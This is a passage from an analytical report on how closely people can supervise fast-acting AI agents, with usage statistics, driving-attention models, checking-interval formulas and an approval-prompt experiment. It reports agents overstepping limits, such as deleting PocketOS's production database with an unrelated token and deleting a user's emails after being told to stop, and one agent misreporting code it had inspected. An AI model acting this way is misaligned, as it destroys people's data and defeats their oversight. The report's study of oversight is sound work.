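An overseer may still struggle to keep up. Tang and colleagues also set timed tasks on simulated websites, such as winning an auction before it closed. The best agent succeeded in 52% of attempts and people in 7%, probably because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. An overseer has the same problem when they have to work out what a page is for before judging a click.

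Agents that use text can be much quicker. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1.9 seconds a step for three existing methods, and 6.7 seconds for a new one that predicts the results of several possible actions before choosing one. These agents ran a fairly small model in simulated, text-only worlds, so the figures are only a rough guide to the speed of a commercial coding agent.

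Some of the remaining delay in computer use comes from the surrounding software. Aggarwal and colleagues note that most setups take two to three seconds to return a new screenshot after an action. They cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, but the agent did not speed up to match. In one case the screenshot arrived before a "Save As" window had opened, and the agent requested a second one 5.8 seconds later. They note that developers have not trained the models at this speed. If developers start to, the interval between actions could shrink again even if the models' reasoning does not improve.

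### How long a turn lasts

The best-known figures on how long people let an agent run come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users set smaller tasks.

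The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, found even shorter turns in Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten lasted less than a minute and a half.

But the median weights all turns equally, regardless of length, and an overseer's exposure depends on time. One 45-minute turn lasts as long as sixty 45-second turns. At an assumed five seconds per action, an agent could take nine actions in the short turn and 540 in the long one. People are also more likely to leave during the long turn.

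### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic also found that more experienced Claude Code users were more likely to use full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

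Anthropic attributes the fall in approvals to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run while they watch, and step in when something goes wrong. If so, fewer approvals don't mean that people have stopped overseeing the agent.

This is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment. In the 91% of turns without one, an overseer who watched closely and saw nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who was out of the room. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Under auto-approval, a person can no longer refuse a bad action at a prompt and has to interrupt to stop it, so interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely.

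The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so a person had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. Someone who uses the agent once a week may never come to supervise it the same way.

Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

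In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted the agent less often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of cases, and the rate was stable over time. Once the agent had finished, they asked for corrections far more often, after about 46% of prompts. Most correction therefore seems to happen in review, which is too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

Agents can also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This safeguard doesn't depend on the overseer's attention, but it works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty.

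People are less involved in complex work. Through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both numbers are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none.

### Longer runs since the summer of 2026

All of these figures predate Claude Code's switch to auto mode as the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

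Multiplying the 45-second median by nine would be wrong, because Vorwerck attributes the increase to sessions pausing less often, so the interruptions presumably include approval prompts. The article also gives no length in minutes. People may also choose auto mode for their longest jobs. The figure measures how long the agent goes without involving a person, whether or not the overseer is watching.

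Many users had already stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic's August announcement reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer).

In Vorwerck's interviews, the time people spend away from their agents varies widely. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when necessary. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes for him to review. Chad Kunsman, who works at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode in bursts of about twenty minutes, but verifies every tool call by hand when changing live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these people as satisfied customers, so their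 examples show what is possible rather than typical use.

Figures for OpenAI's Codex show total running time instead of turn length. According to Antoine Buteau's summary of the company's data, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. At the 99th percentile the total was 71 hours in one day, which is possible only with several agents running at once and is more than anyone could watch. OpenAI also reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour, but the agent may have finished it much sooner.

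Some agents are designed to run in the background. GitHub's Copilot can work on a task alone and submit the result as a pull request, a proposed set of changes for someone to accept or reject. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, found no human intervention in 58% of these pull requests. When people did intervene, Copilot's next stretch of work was 8.4 minutes shorter than its first, so the first unsupervised stretch probably lasted more than 8.4 minutes in a typical case.

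### One call in 125

Most of what agents do during these stretches can be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. It sampled calls at random from its API and had Claude judge each one from the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Anthropic checked the results against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its researchers could not read the customers' records themselves.

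Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful. Most emails to customers, for example, presumably contain what they should. Some of the riskiest calls in the sample were probably tests with no real consequences. However, the sampling method gives the most weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where edits are usually easy to reverse. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher in other kinds of work.

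At a share of 0.8%, or one call in 125, an agent that acts every five seconds would make an irreversible call about every ten minutes on average. These calls are not evenly spread, and the damage from a wrong one ranges from an embarrassing email to a deletion that can shut down a business.

Whether an action is reversible may also depend on information that isn't in the call itself. A request to delete a disk looks the same whether the hosting company erases the data at once or keeps it for two days, so neither the agent that sends the request nor a model that judges the request alone can determine whether the data will be recoverable.

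### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking-management software for car-rental firms. The database held the live data that PocketOS's customers depend on. The company's founder described the events the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It then found an API token, a string of characters that works like a password, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let its holder delete stored data. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database,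 to delete a volume, a virtual disk that held the production data.

Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation, deleting the backups along with the data. Crane writes that this took nine seconds but doesn't say exactly which steps that includes.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, and he spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

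Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had offsite disaster backups, and Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the whole recovery at two days. The deletion was reversible, but nobody at PocketOS knew it, and the weekend was still lost.

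*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms Crane's account of the token, the request and the immediate deletion. Crane writes that Railway stored the backups on the deleted volume and that they were lost with it, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable. Crane also complains that every token had full access. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed.

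According to both accounts, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion if someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, but it had no such window because the deletion went through the API. Railway knew about this difference, because an employee had explained it in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer who lost a database that month. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the API.

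The agent's reasons are much less certain than its actions. When Crane demanded to know why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession. The guess fits the facts, since the agent was working in staging, but a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible account from the conversation so far, which may not match what led to the action.

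An overseer reading the log would have had some warning, because an agent with a login problem in a test system has little reason to use a token from an unrelated file. At the speeds measured above, the overseer might have had a few seconds, or perhaps a minute, to interrupt the agent before it sent the request, which could not be stopped once sent.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue lost her emails more gradually, while she was ordering OpenClaw to stop. The screenshot Willison describes also shows some of the agent's commands. One searched the inbox for up to twenty messages at a time. Another, labeled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything from before February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. The agent later wrote a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

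TechBriefly (2026) puts the number of emails at more than 200, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* refers to thousands. The IBTimes UK article quotes Yue telling the agent afterwards that she could not stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host", meaning the programs running on her computer at home.

She had reason to trust the agent. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her admitting that she "got overconfident". Like the Volvo drivers after half an hour of faultless driving, she had seen the system succeed only in easier conditions.

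Yue inferred that the agent had lost her instruction to wait, and she may well be right. According to Gizmodo, the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which seems to contradict her. But the agent's statement is also weak evidence, because Yue had just told it that it had acted without her approval, and it may simply have agreed.

Neither explanation covers the worst part of the incident, which is that the agent kept deleting after she had told it to stop. A lost instruction could explain only why it started. Perhaps the software did not pass new messages to the model until the current job had finished. The agent apologized and wrote that it had saved a permanent rule to get explicit approval first, but this was another written instruction, the same kind of safeguard that had just failed.

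### Harm in one call and harm that builds up

A single call did all the damage to the PocketOS database. An overseer who returned after a minute would have found the same loss as one who returned after an hour, though recovery could have started sooner. Only a safeguard in place before the call, such as a token with fewer permissions or a required approval, could have prevented the loss. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. A check-in only helps if the overseer reads it, and most of the paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a dangerous command.

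The longer the agent ran in Yue's inbox, the more emails it deleted. If it deleted 200 over five minutes, which is only a guess, stopping it one minute earlier would have saved about 40. The time the overseer spends away, re-orienting and stopping the agent all adds to the damage. Gradual harm like this can be harder to recognize at first, because one old email moving to the trash looks like ordinary tidying.

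Counting an agent's calls can understate what it does, because one command can start a process that keeps running. Anthropic describes a session at the company in which Claude tried to shut down programs across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a shared computer cluster). Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, interrupting Claude might not have stopped the deletions, because the cluster could have kept working through the queue.

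## Working out a safe time away

John Senders spent much of his career studying how often a person needs to look at something that keeps changing. In his best-known experiments, drivers wore a visor that repeatedly blocked their view of the road. *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving* (Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues, 1967) describes these experiments, which varied either the car's speed or the length of the blackouts, first on an interstate highway and then on a racetrack. The faster the car went, the shorter the blackouts had to be. A half-second look between blackouts was enough for an experienced driver to keep control.

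In *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited*, Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues (2016) recalculated the results for one driver, J.W.S., presumably Senders himself. He could drive about 30 meters without seeing the road, whatever his speed. That is three seconds at 10 meters per second (22 miles per hour), but one second at 30 meters per second.

Senders explained this in terms of uncertainty. During a blackout, the driver becomes less and less sure where the car is in its lane and whether anything has appeared ahead. Once the uncertainty passes a threshold, the driver has to look again. Kujala and colleagues assume that it grows with each event the driver has to keep track of, such as an approaching car, which gives a simple formula:

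Distance driven blind = uncertainty the driver tolerates ÷ events per meter of road

For example, a driver who tolerates six events' worth of uncertainty can drive 30 meters blind on a road with one event every five meters, but only 15 meters if events are twice as frequent. In a driving simulator test of this idea, 97 people chose both their speed and the length of their blackouts. The distance they drove blind varied with the type of road much as expected. The time varied less, presumably because people slow down where more is going on.

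For an AI agent, the natural equivalent of distance is the number of actions. A slow computer-use agent from mid-2025 took 50 seconds per action, so an overseer comfortable with six unseen actions could leave it alone for five minutes. If the agent acted every five seconds, the overseer could leave it alone for only half a minute.

*Cadence* (2026) describes software that inspects coding agents automatically and sets its checking interval in steps. The interval grows by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, each time the agent needs only light guidance, and drops back to its starting value when the agent is seriously off course. Without the maximum, a long run of harmless steps would keep stretching the interval, much as it does for human overseers, even if the next step could do great damage.

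Senders and colleagues called their uncertainty model "a fair approximation of actual behavior" but left open whether it was good enough to help design roads and cars. In *Testing Senders' Visual Occlusion Model*, Chen and Milgram (2023) write that researchers had seldom tested the model's assumption that people predict what is happening while they cannot see.

The National Academies based their measure of drivers' uncertainty on this model. By itself, the measure was a much weaker predictor of rear-end crashes and near-crashes than whether the driver was looking away from three seconds to one second beforehand. The model may therefore be better at describing when drivers feel the need to look than when looking away is dangerous.

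### Watching dials

Senders also borrowed a theorem from communications engineering. To reconstruct a fluctuating signal from separate readings, an engineer has to take readings at no less than about twice the signal's highest frequency. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, applied this to a person watching a pointer on a dial:

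Looks needed per second = 2W

Here W is the highest frequency in the pointer's movement, in cycles per second. A person has to look at a pointer with a W of 0.48 about once a second, and at one with a W of 0.03 about every 17 seconds. Multiplying the number of looks per second by the length of a look in seconds gives the share of the person's time that the dial takes up. If the shares for all the dials total more than 100%, one person can't look at every dial as often as required.

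*Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (Eisma, 2021) describes a replication in which 86 people watched six dials and pressed a key when a pointer crossed a limit. Their looks averaged about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the dial, so the ideal schedule would have taken about 125% of their time. According to the line the researchers fitted to the results, people looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the theorem requires, and at the slowest more than three times as often. Someone who oversees one busy agent and several quiet ones may also divide their attention too evenly.

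The theorem can't supply a checking rate for an agent, however, because it applies only to signals with a known maximum frequency. An agent can read files for an hour and then delete a database in a single call.

Senders and colleagues acknowledged another limitation. Most people who watch instruments only want to know whether the signal has gone outside acceptable limits, so they don't need to reconstruct all of it. They should look when the chance that it is outside those limits exceeds a threshold, which depends on how burdensome a look is and how much harm missing the problem would do.

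In his doctoral thesis, which Eisma quotes, Senders gave the example of an adult reading on a lawn while a baby crawls near a swimming pool. The adult should look up sooner if the baby was near the edge or heading toward it at the last look, or if it crawls fast. An overseer could apply the same reasoning to an agent working close to live data. People already seem to do something like this with dials, since those in the replication were more likely to look at one if its pointer was moving fast or was close to the limit.

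### Sheridan's supervisor

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, turned the choice of when to look into a calculation. His supervisor takes a reading of a process, sets the controls as well as possible, and leaves them alone until the next reading. The settings become less suitable as the process changes, but every reading costs something. In simplified form, the supervisor chooses the interval T that gives the highest value of:

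Average value per minute between readings − (cost of a reading ÷ T)

The first part falls as T grows, because the supervisor relies on old information for longer. The second part also falls, because the cost of each reading is spread over more minutes. Sheridan estimated the first part using Bayesian preposterior analysis, which means working out before a reading how much better the supervisor can expect to do after it.

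People don't necessarily follow the best strategy. When Sheridan and Rouse had participants predict a randomly varying signal at their own pace, the participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were optimal. In Parasuraman's engine-gauge experiment, by contrast, people with other tasks checked a steadily reliable system too little. Their situation is closer to that of someone overseeing an agent.

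### Getting back in time

The model below calculates the longest time an overseer can be away and still prevent a particular mistake, which Sheridan's trade-off does not directly provide. The model is new and untested, it does not come from the studies above, and its numbers are illustrative.

As with the pan of milk, the time away (T), the re-orientation time (r) and the stop time (s) must fit within the time to irreversible harm (h). In the worst case, the first sign of a wrong action appears just after the overseer looks away, and they are in time if:

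T + r + s ≤ h

If h is nine seconds and r and s add up to six, the overseer can safely look away for three seconds.

The error will usually start later in the lapse, which gives the overseer a better chance. Suppose it is equally likely to start at any moment while they are away. An error that starts t seconds into the lapse becomes irreversible at t + h, and the agent stops at T + r + s. The overseer is therefore too late if t is less than T + r + s − h, and the chance of this is:

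Chance of being too late = (T + r + s − h) ÷ T

A negative result counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. For a ten-second lapse, the result is (10 + 6 − 9) / 10, or 70%.

| Time away (T) | Chance of being too late if an error starts |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0% |
| 4 seconds | 25% |
| 6 seconds | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 70% |
| 30 seconds | 90% |

The chance of being too late rises steeply just past the safe limit and then levels off. Cutting a lapse from 30 seconds to 20 therefore barely lowers the chance, while cutting it from six seconds to three eliminates it. Faster recovery can help as much as a shorter lapse. With a ten-second lapse, halving either r + s (to three seconds) or the lapse (to five seconds) lowers the chance from 70% to 40%.

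These percentages apply only if an error starts during the lapse, which may be very unlikely. If the agent makes one such error every 600 minutes, the chance that it starts in a particular ten-second lapse is 1 in 3,600. The chance that it also becomes irreversible before the overseer can stop it is about 1 in 5,100. Someone who looked away for ten seconds a hundred times a day would go about seven weeks on average before any harm occurred, and might wrongly conclude in that time that the habit is safe.

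If r + s is greater than h, the overseer is always too late, even if T is zero. Someone who has been watching closely should need less time to understand an error than someone who has just returned, so r is smaller for them. But r is never zero, because they still have to read the action and realize it is wrong.

Watching can therefore be useless if the agent acts quickly. Suppose the first sign of trouble comes three actions before the harm, and r and s add up to 30 seconds. If the agent takes 50 seconds per action, h is 150 seconds and the overseer can look away for two minutes. If it takes five seconds per action, h is only 15 seconds, and the overseer would be too late even if they never looked away.

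*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may be unable to oversee agents effectively if the agents act at superhuman speed, especially when several interact. It also doubts that emergency stops and rollbacks will always work. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself first and then calls a person.

Whether an overseer has enough time also depends on the agent's setup. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and concluded that the same model doing the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between points of human involvement. They separated cases in which nobody could intervene in time from cases in which the intervention or handover itself failed. In this report's terms, h is too short in the first kind of case, and s is too long in the second, as it was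 for Summer Yue.

The model uses fixed values for h, r and s, but in practice they vary, so planning around averages can be unsafe. Suppose half of an agent's errors become irreversible after five seconds and half after 13, so the average is still nine. If r + s is six seconds, an overseer who looks away for three seconds will be too late to stop the faster half of the errors, even though the same lapse would be safe if h were always nine. An overseer who wants to be safe should plan for the shortest h that is reasonably likely.

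### Damage that builds up

When errors do more damage the longer they run, an overseer has to balance the time spent checking against the damage. The formula for this also rests on a simple model, in which c is the number of minutes the overseer spends on one check, λ (lambda) is the number of errors per minute, and k is the number of minutes of repair work an error adds for each minute it runs.

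If the overseer checks every T minutes, checking costs c ÷ T per minute. An error that starts at a random moment runs for half an interval on average before the next check, so it does k × T ÷ 2 of damage. Multiplying that by the error rate gives the average damage per minute:

Total cost per minute = c ÷ T + λkT ÷ 2

As T grows, the checking cost falls and the damage rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

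T = √(2c ÷ (λk))

Suppose a check takes one minute, the agent makes one error every 600 minutes (λ = 1/600), and each minute an error goes unnoticed adds three minutes of repair work (k = 3). Then λk is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.005. Two divided by 0.005 is 400, whose square root is 20, so the overseer should check every 20 minutes.

| Checking interval | Checking, minutes per hour | Damage, minutes per hour | Total |
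|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 40 minutes | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 9 | 10 |

An overseer can only guess at λ and k, but the exact interval isn't critical. Checking twice or half as often as is optimal raises the total cost by only a quarter.

Because of the square root, the best interval changes less than the risk does. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the overseer should wait only twice as long between checks. If it also does damage four times as fast, the interval goes back to 20 minutes. A more reliable agent can therefore need checking just as often if it also works faster or has more access.

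An overseer who returns after a longer absence has more to read, but this doesn't change the best interval. If each minute of the agent's work takes six seconds to read, an hour of work takes six minutes to read, however the overseer divides it up. Only the part of c that is the same for every check affects the best interval, such as the time spent breaking off other work and finding one's place in it again. The best interval also doesn't depend on r or s, because they add the same amount of damage to every error, whatever the interval.

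*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) derives a very similar square-root formula for how many weeks to wait before retesting an agent whose performance drifts. It traces the reasoning to Duncan's work in the 1950s on control charts, which manufacturers use to decide when a process needs attention.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled a related trade-off between the time spent on checks and the time needed to redo work after an error, since one early mistake can spoil every later step. They tested the model with 48 participants, who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. When the agent asked for checks at points calculated from the model, participants finished tasks 13.54% faster on average than when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of them preferred the intermediate checks.

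The saving would probably be smaller now. The researchers had error-prone agents in mind, and cited success rates of 30% to 60% on several sets of long tasks. When an agent makes fewer errors, the best interval between checks is longer and there is less work to redo.

The formula also assumes a constant error rate, but an overseer can learn from what the agent does. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later the agent wrongly reported that a setup step was missing from code it had already inspected. An overseer who noticed the first slip might reasonably conclude that the agent was four times as error-prone as they had thought. The best interval would then fall from 20 minutes to 10.

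### If a check finds only half the errors

The calculation so far assumes that a check finds every error. If a check finds only half of them, the best interval depends on why it misses the others.

Suppose the overseer misses errors at random, and each check has a 50% chance of finding an error that is still running. An error then survives one extra interval on average, so it runs for 1.5T minutes instead of 0.5T. This triples the damage for a given T and shortens the best interval from 20 minutes to about 11.5. Even at that interval, the total loss rises from 6 to about 10.4 minutes per hour.

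Now suppose the same half of the errors escapes every check because the overseer can't recognize them. Checking more often doesn't help with these errors, so the overseer should set the interval for the half they can catch, which means halving λ in the formula. The best interval then rises to about 28 minutes, and the unrecognized errors keep doing damage until something else reveals them.

The second case may be common. Most people who missed a planted fault in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues felt sure of the code, so looking at it again would probably not have helped them, though a different test might have.

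### Damage done in a single call

Some errors do all their damage at once, as the deletion of the PocketOS database did. If each error costs a fixed amount D however long it goes unnoticed, the formula becomes:

Total cost per minute = c ÷ T + λD

The damage no longer depends on T, the time between checks. Checking more often takes more effort without reducing the damage, so the best policy in this model is never to check. *Reliability of AI Agents* similarly proves that testing has no value if nobody can use the results to adjust the repairs.

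That leaves safeguards that act before the call, such as approval prompts, but reading prompts takes time. Under a simple rule from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person should review an action if the expected harm from not reviewing it is greater than the cost of the review.

Suppose reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. A deletion has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a wrong one would lose 16 hours of work. The expected loss is about 58 seconds, so the prompt is worth reading. If an edit has the same chance of being wrong but would take ten minutes to repair, the expected loss is 0.6 seconds, so the overseer would do better to let it through without reading the prompt.

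If errors don't spread, this rule means reviewing either every action of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also considers errors that spread through later unreviewed actions, which make partial review worthwhile. In its example, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when the harm is 80% of that cost. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, and the percentages depend on assumed values.

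The rule also assumes that a review catches the error. If the overseer would catch only half of the wrong deletions, reading the prompt is worth 29 seconds instead of 58. That is still more than the 20 seconds it takes, but if they would catch only a quarter, reading would take longer than it is worth.

### What carries over from driving

In driving, the danger of looking away depends on how fast things can change. The National Academies conclude that a glance is perfectly safe only if the driver has left enough margin to handle a rapid change during the glance. For an overseer, that margin is h − (r + s). The drivers in the study did not seem to leave much more distance when they looked away. An overseer can make the same mistake by going to a meeting while an agent runs with broad permissions.

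The finding that risk grows with time away also applies here, but the reason depends on the kind of harm. A longer absence makes the overseer more likely to return too late and gives gradual damage more time to build up. When a single call does the harm, the risk grows simply because the agent takes more actions, and it would grow just as fast if the overseer watched without approving anything.

Drivers need time to recover when they return to the task. Overseers do too, and probably need longer. Senders's drivers could keep control with half-second looks because a glance at the road shows the car's position in its lane almost at once. A glance at an agent's log shows only a few lines of text, so if an overseer needs 20 seconds of reading to judge what the agent is doing, a half-second look every ten seconds won't be enough.

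The advice to drivers to replace long glances with short ones doesn't carry over well to agents. A driver can see in a short glance back at the road that the gap ahead is closing, but each return to an agent takes a fixed amount of effort, so a few proper checks are usually better than many quick ones. A quick glance is still useful if the screen has a clear sign of trouble or shows that the agent is waiting for an answer.

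An agent's errors are also harder to see than a braking car, which looks larger as it gets closer, because a wrong action may look like all the others. The coding agent that reported a missing setup step gave a false account of code it had already inspected, and an overseer who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it. Because h is measured from the first *visible* sign of an error, it is zero when that sign appears only once the harm is complete.

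In other respects, overseeing an agent can be much easier than driving, because an agent can pause between steps and wait for approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that, while they wait, agents continue with steps that don't depend on the one awaiting approval.

Agents may not pause at the right moments. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found that the agents very rarely asked for confirmation. When an agent did pause, it was usually because it could not continue, for example because it lacked login details. Six of the eight people in their preliminary study said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time.

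The two-second limit itself does not apply to agents, because it depends on the speed of traffic. In the examples above, the safe time away from an agent was two minutes in one case, three seconds in another, and zero in a third. The 20-minute checking interval, unlike a safe time away, allows some damage in exchange for fewer interruptions. Checking every 20 minutes would not prevent an agent from deleting a live database in one call.

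## What people miss when they approve or watch an agent

An approval prompt can prevent a disaster caused by a single call, such as deleting a database, but only if the person answering it recognizes the danger. In August 2026 Anthropic published a large experiment on how often people recognize such dangers.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it could not run anything dangerous.

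Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode's automated check, which reviews each action before it runs. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
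| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed. They refused six, presumably because some of the commands the check missed also looked harmless to the testers.

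Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the command's timing was random, part of the drop may come from testers who got through more prompts because they clicked quickly.

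The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People relax in such settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82% of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know somebody is evaluating them often take more care than usual. The refusal rate on people's own machines could well be higher than 13.6%, but the experiment can't show by how much.

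Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. That matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

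Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic itself advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice is consistent with the experiment if people do better with a few prompts they know matter than with a long stream of routine ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of an agent's work. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. A model reviewed the actions for a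 third group.

The group that set rules made 140 of them, four per person, so it had 35 people and faced 245 overreaching actions. Of these, 148 ran, so the group stopped about 40%. Yan reports that the group that answered every prompt did 20 percentage points better, so it must have stopped about 60%.

That is far more than 13.6%, probably because Yan's prompts described the actions in everyday terms and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of harmless ones. The two rates don't measure exactly the same thing, though. Someone may approve an unrequested purchase because they are happy with it, which is a less likely reason to approve a clearly dangerous command.

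### What an approval rate can show

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is hard to interpret without a baseline. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands approves 99.9% of them, and someone who never reads a prompt approves 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes perfect review from none. Users who refuse 3% are refusing 30 times as many commands as that perfect reviewer would, probably mostly because the commands were unhelpful rather than dangerous.

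Salerno and colleagues quote an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate has fallen by more than half. People may be reading less, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad commands, and we can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

It also leaves out every prompt that users have turned off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run almost any code.

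The same users reject 39% of plans. Habit may be one reason, since people see plans less often than prompts, but a plan also gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information. A plan also usually arrives before the work starts, when the user is still focused on the task.

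In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected to prompts because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The true figures for skimming and default approval are probably higher, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

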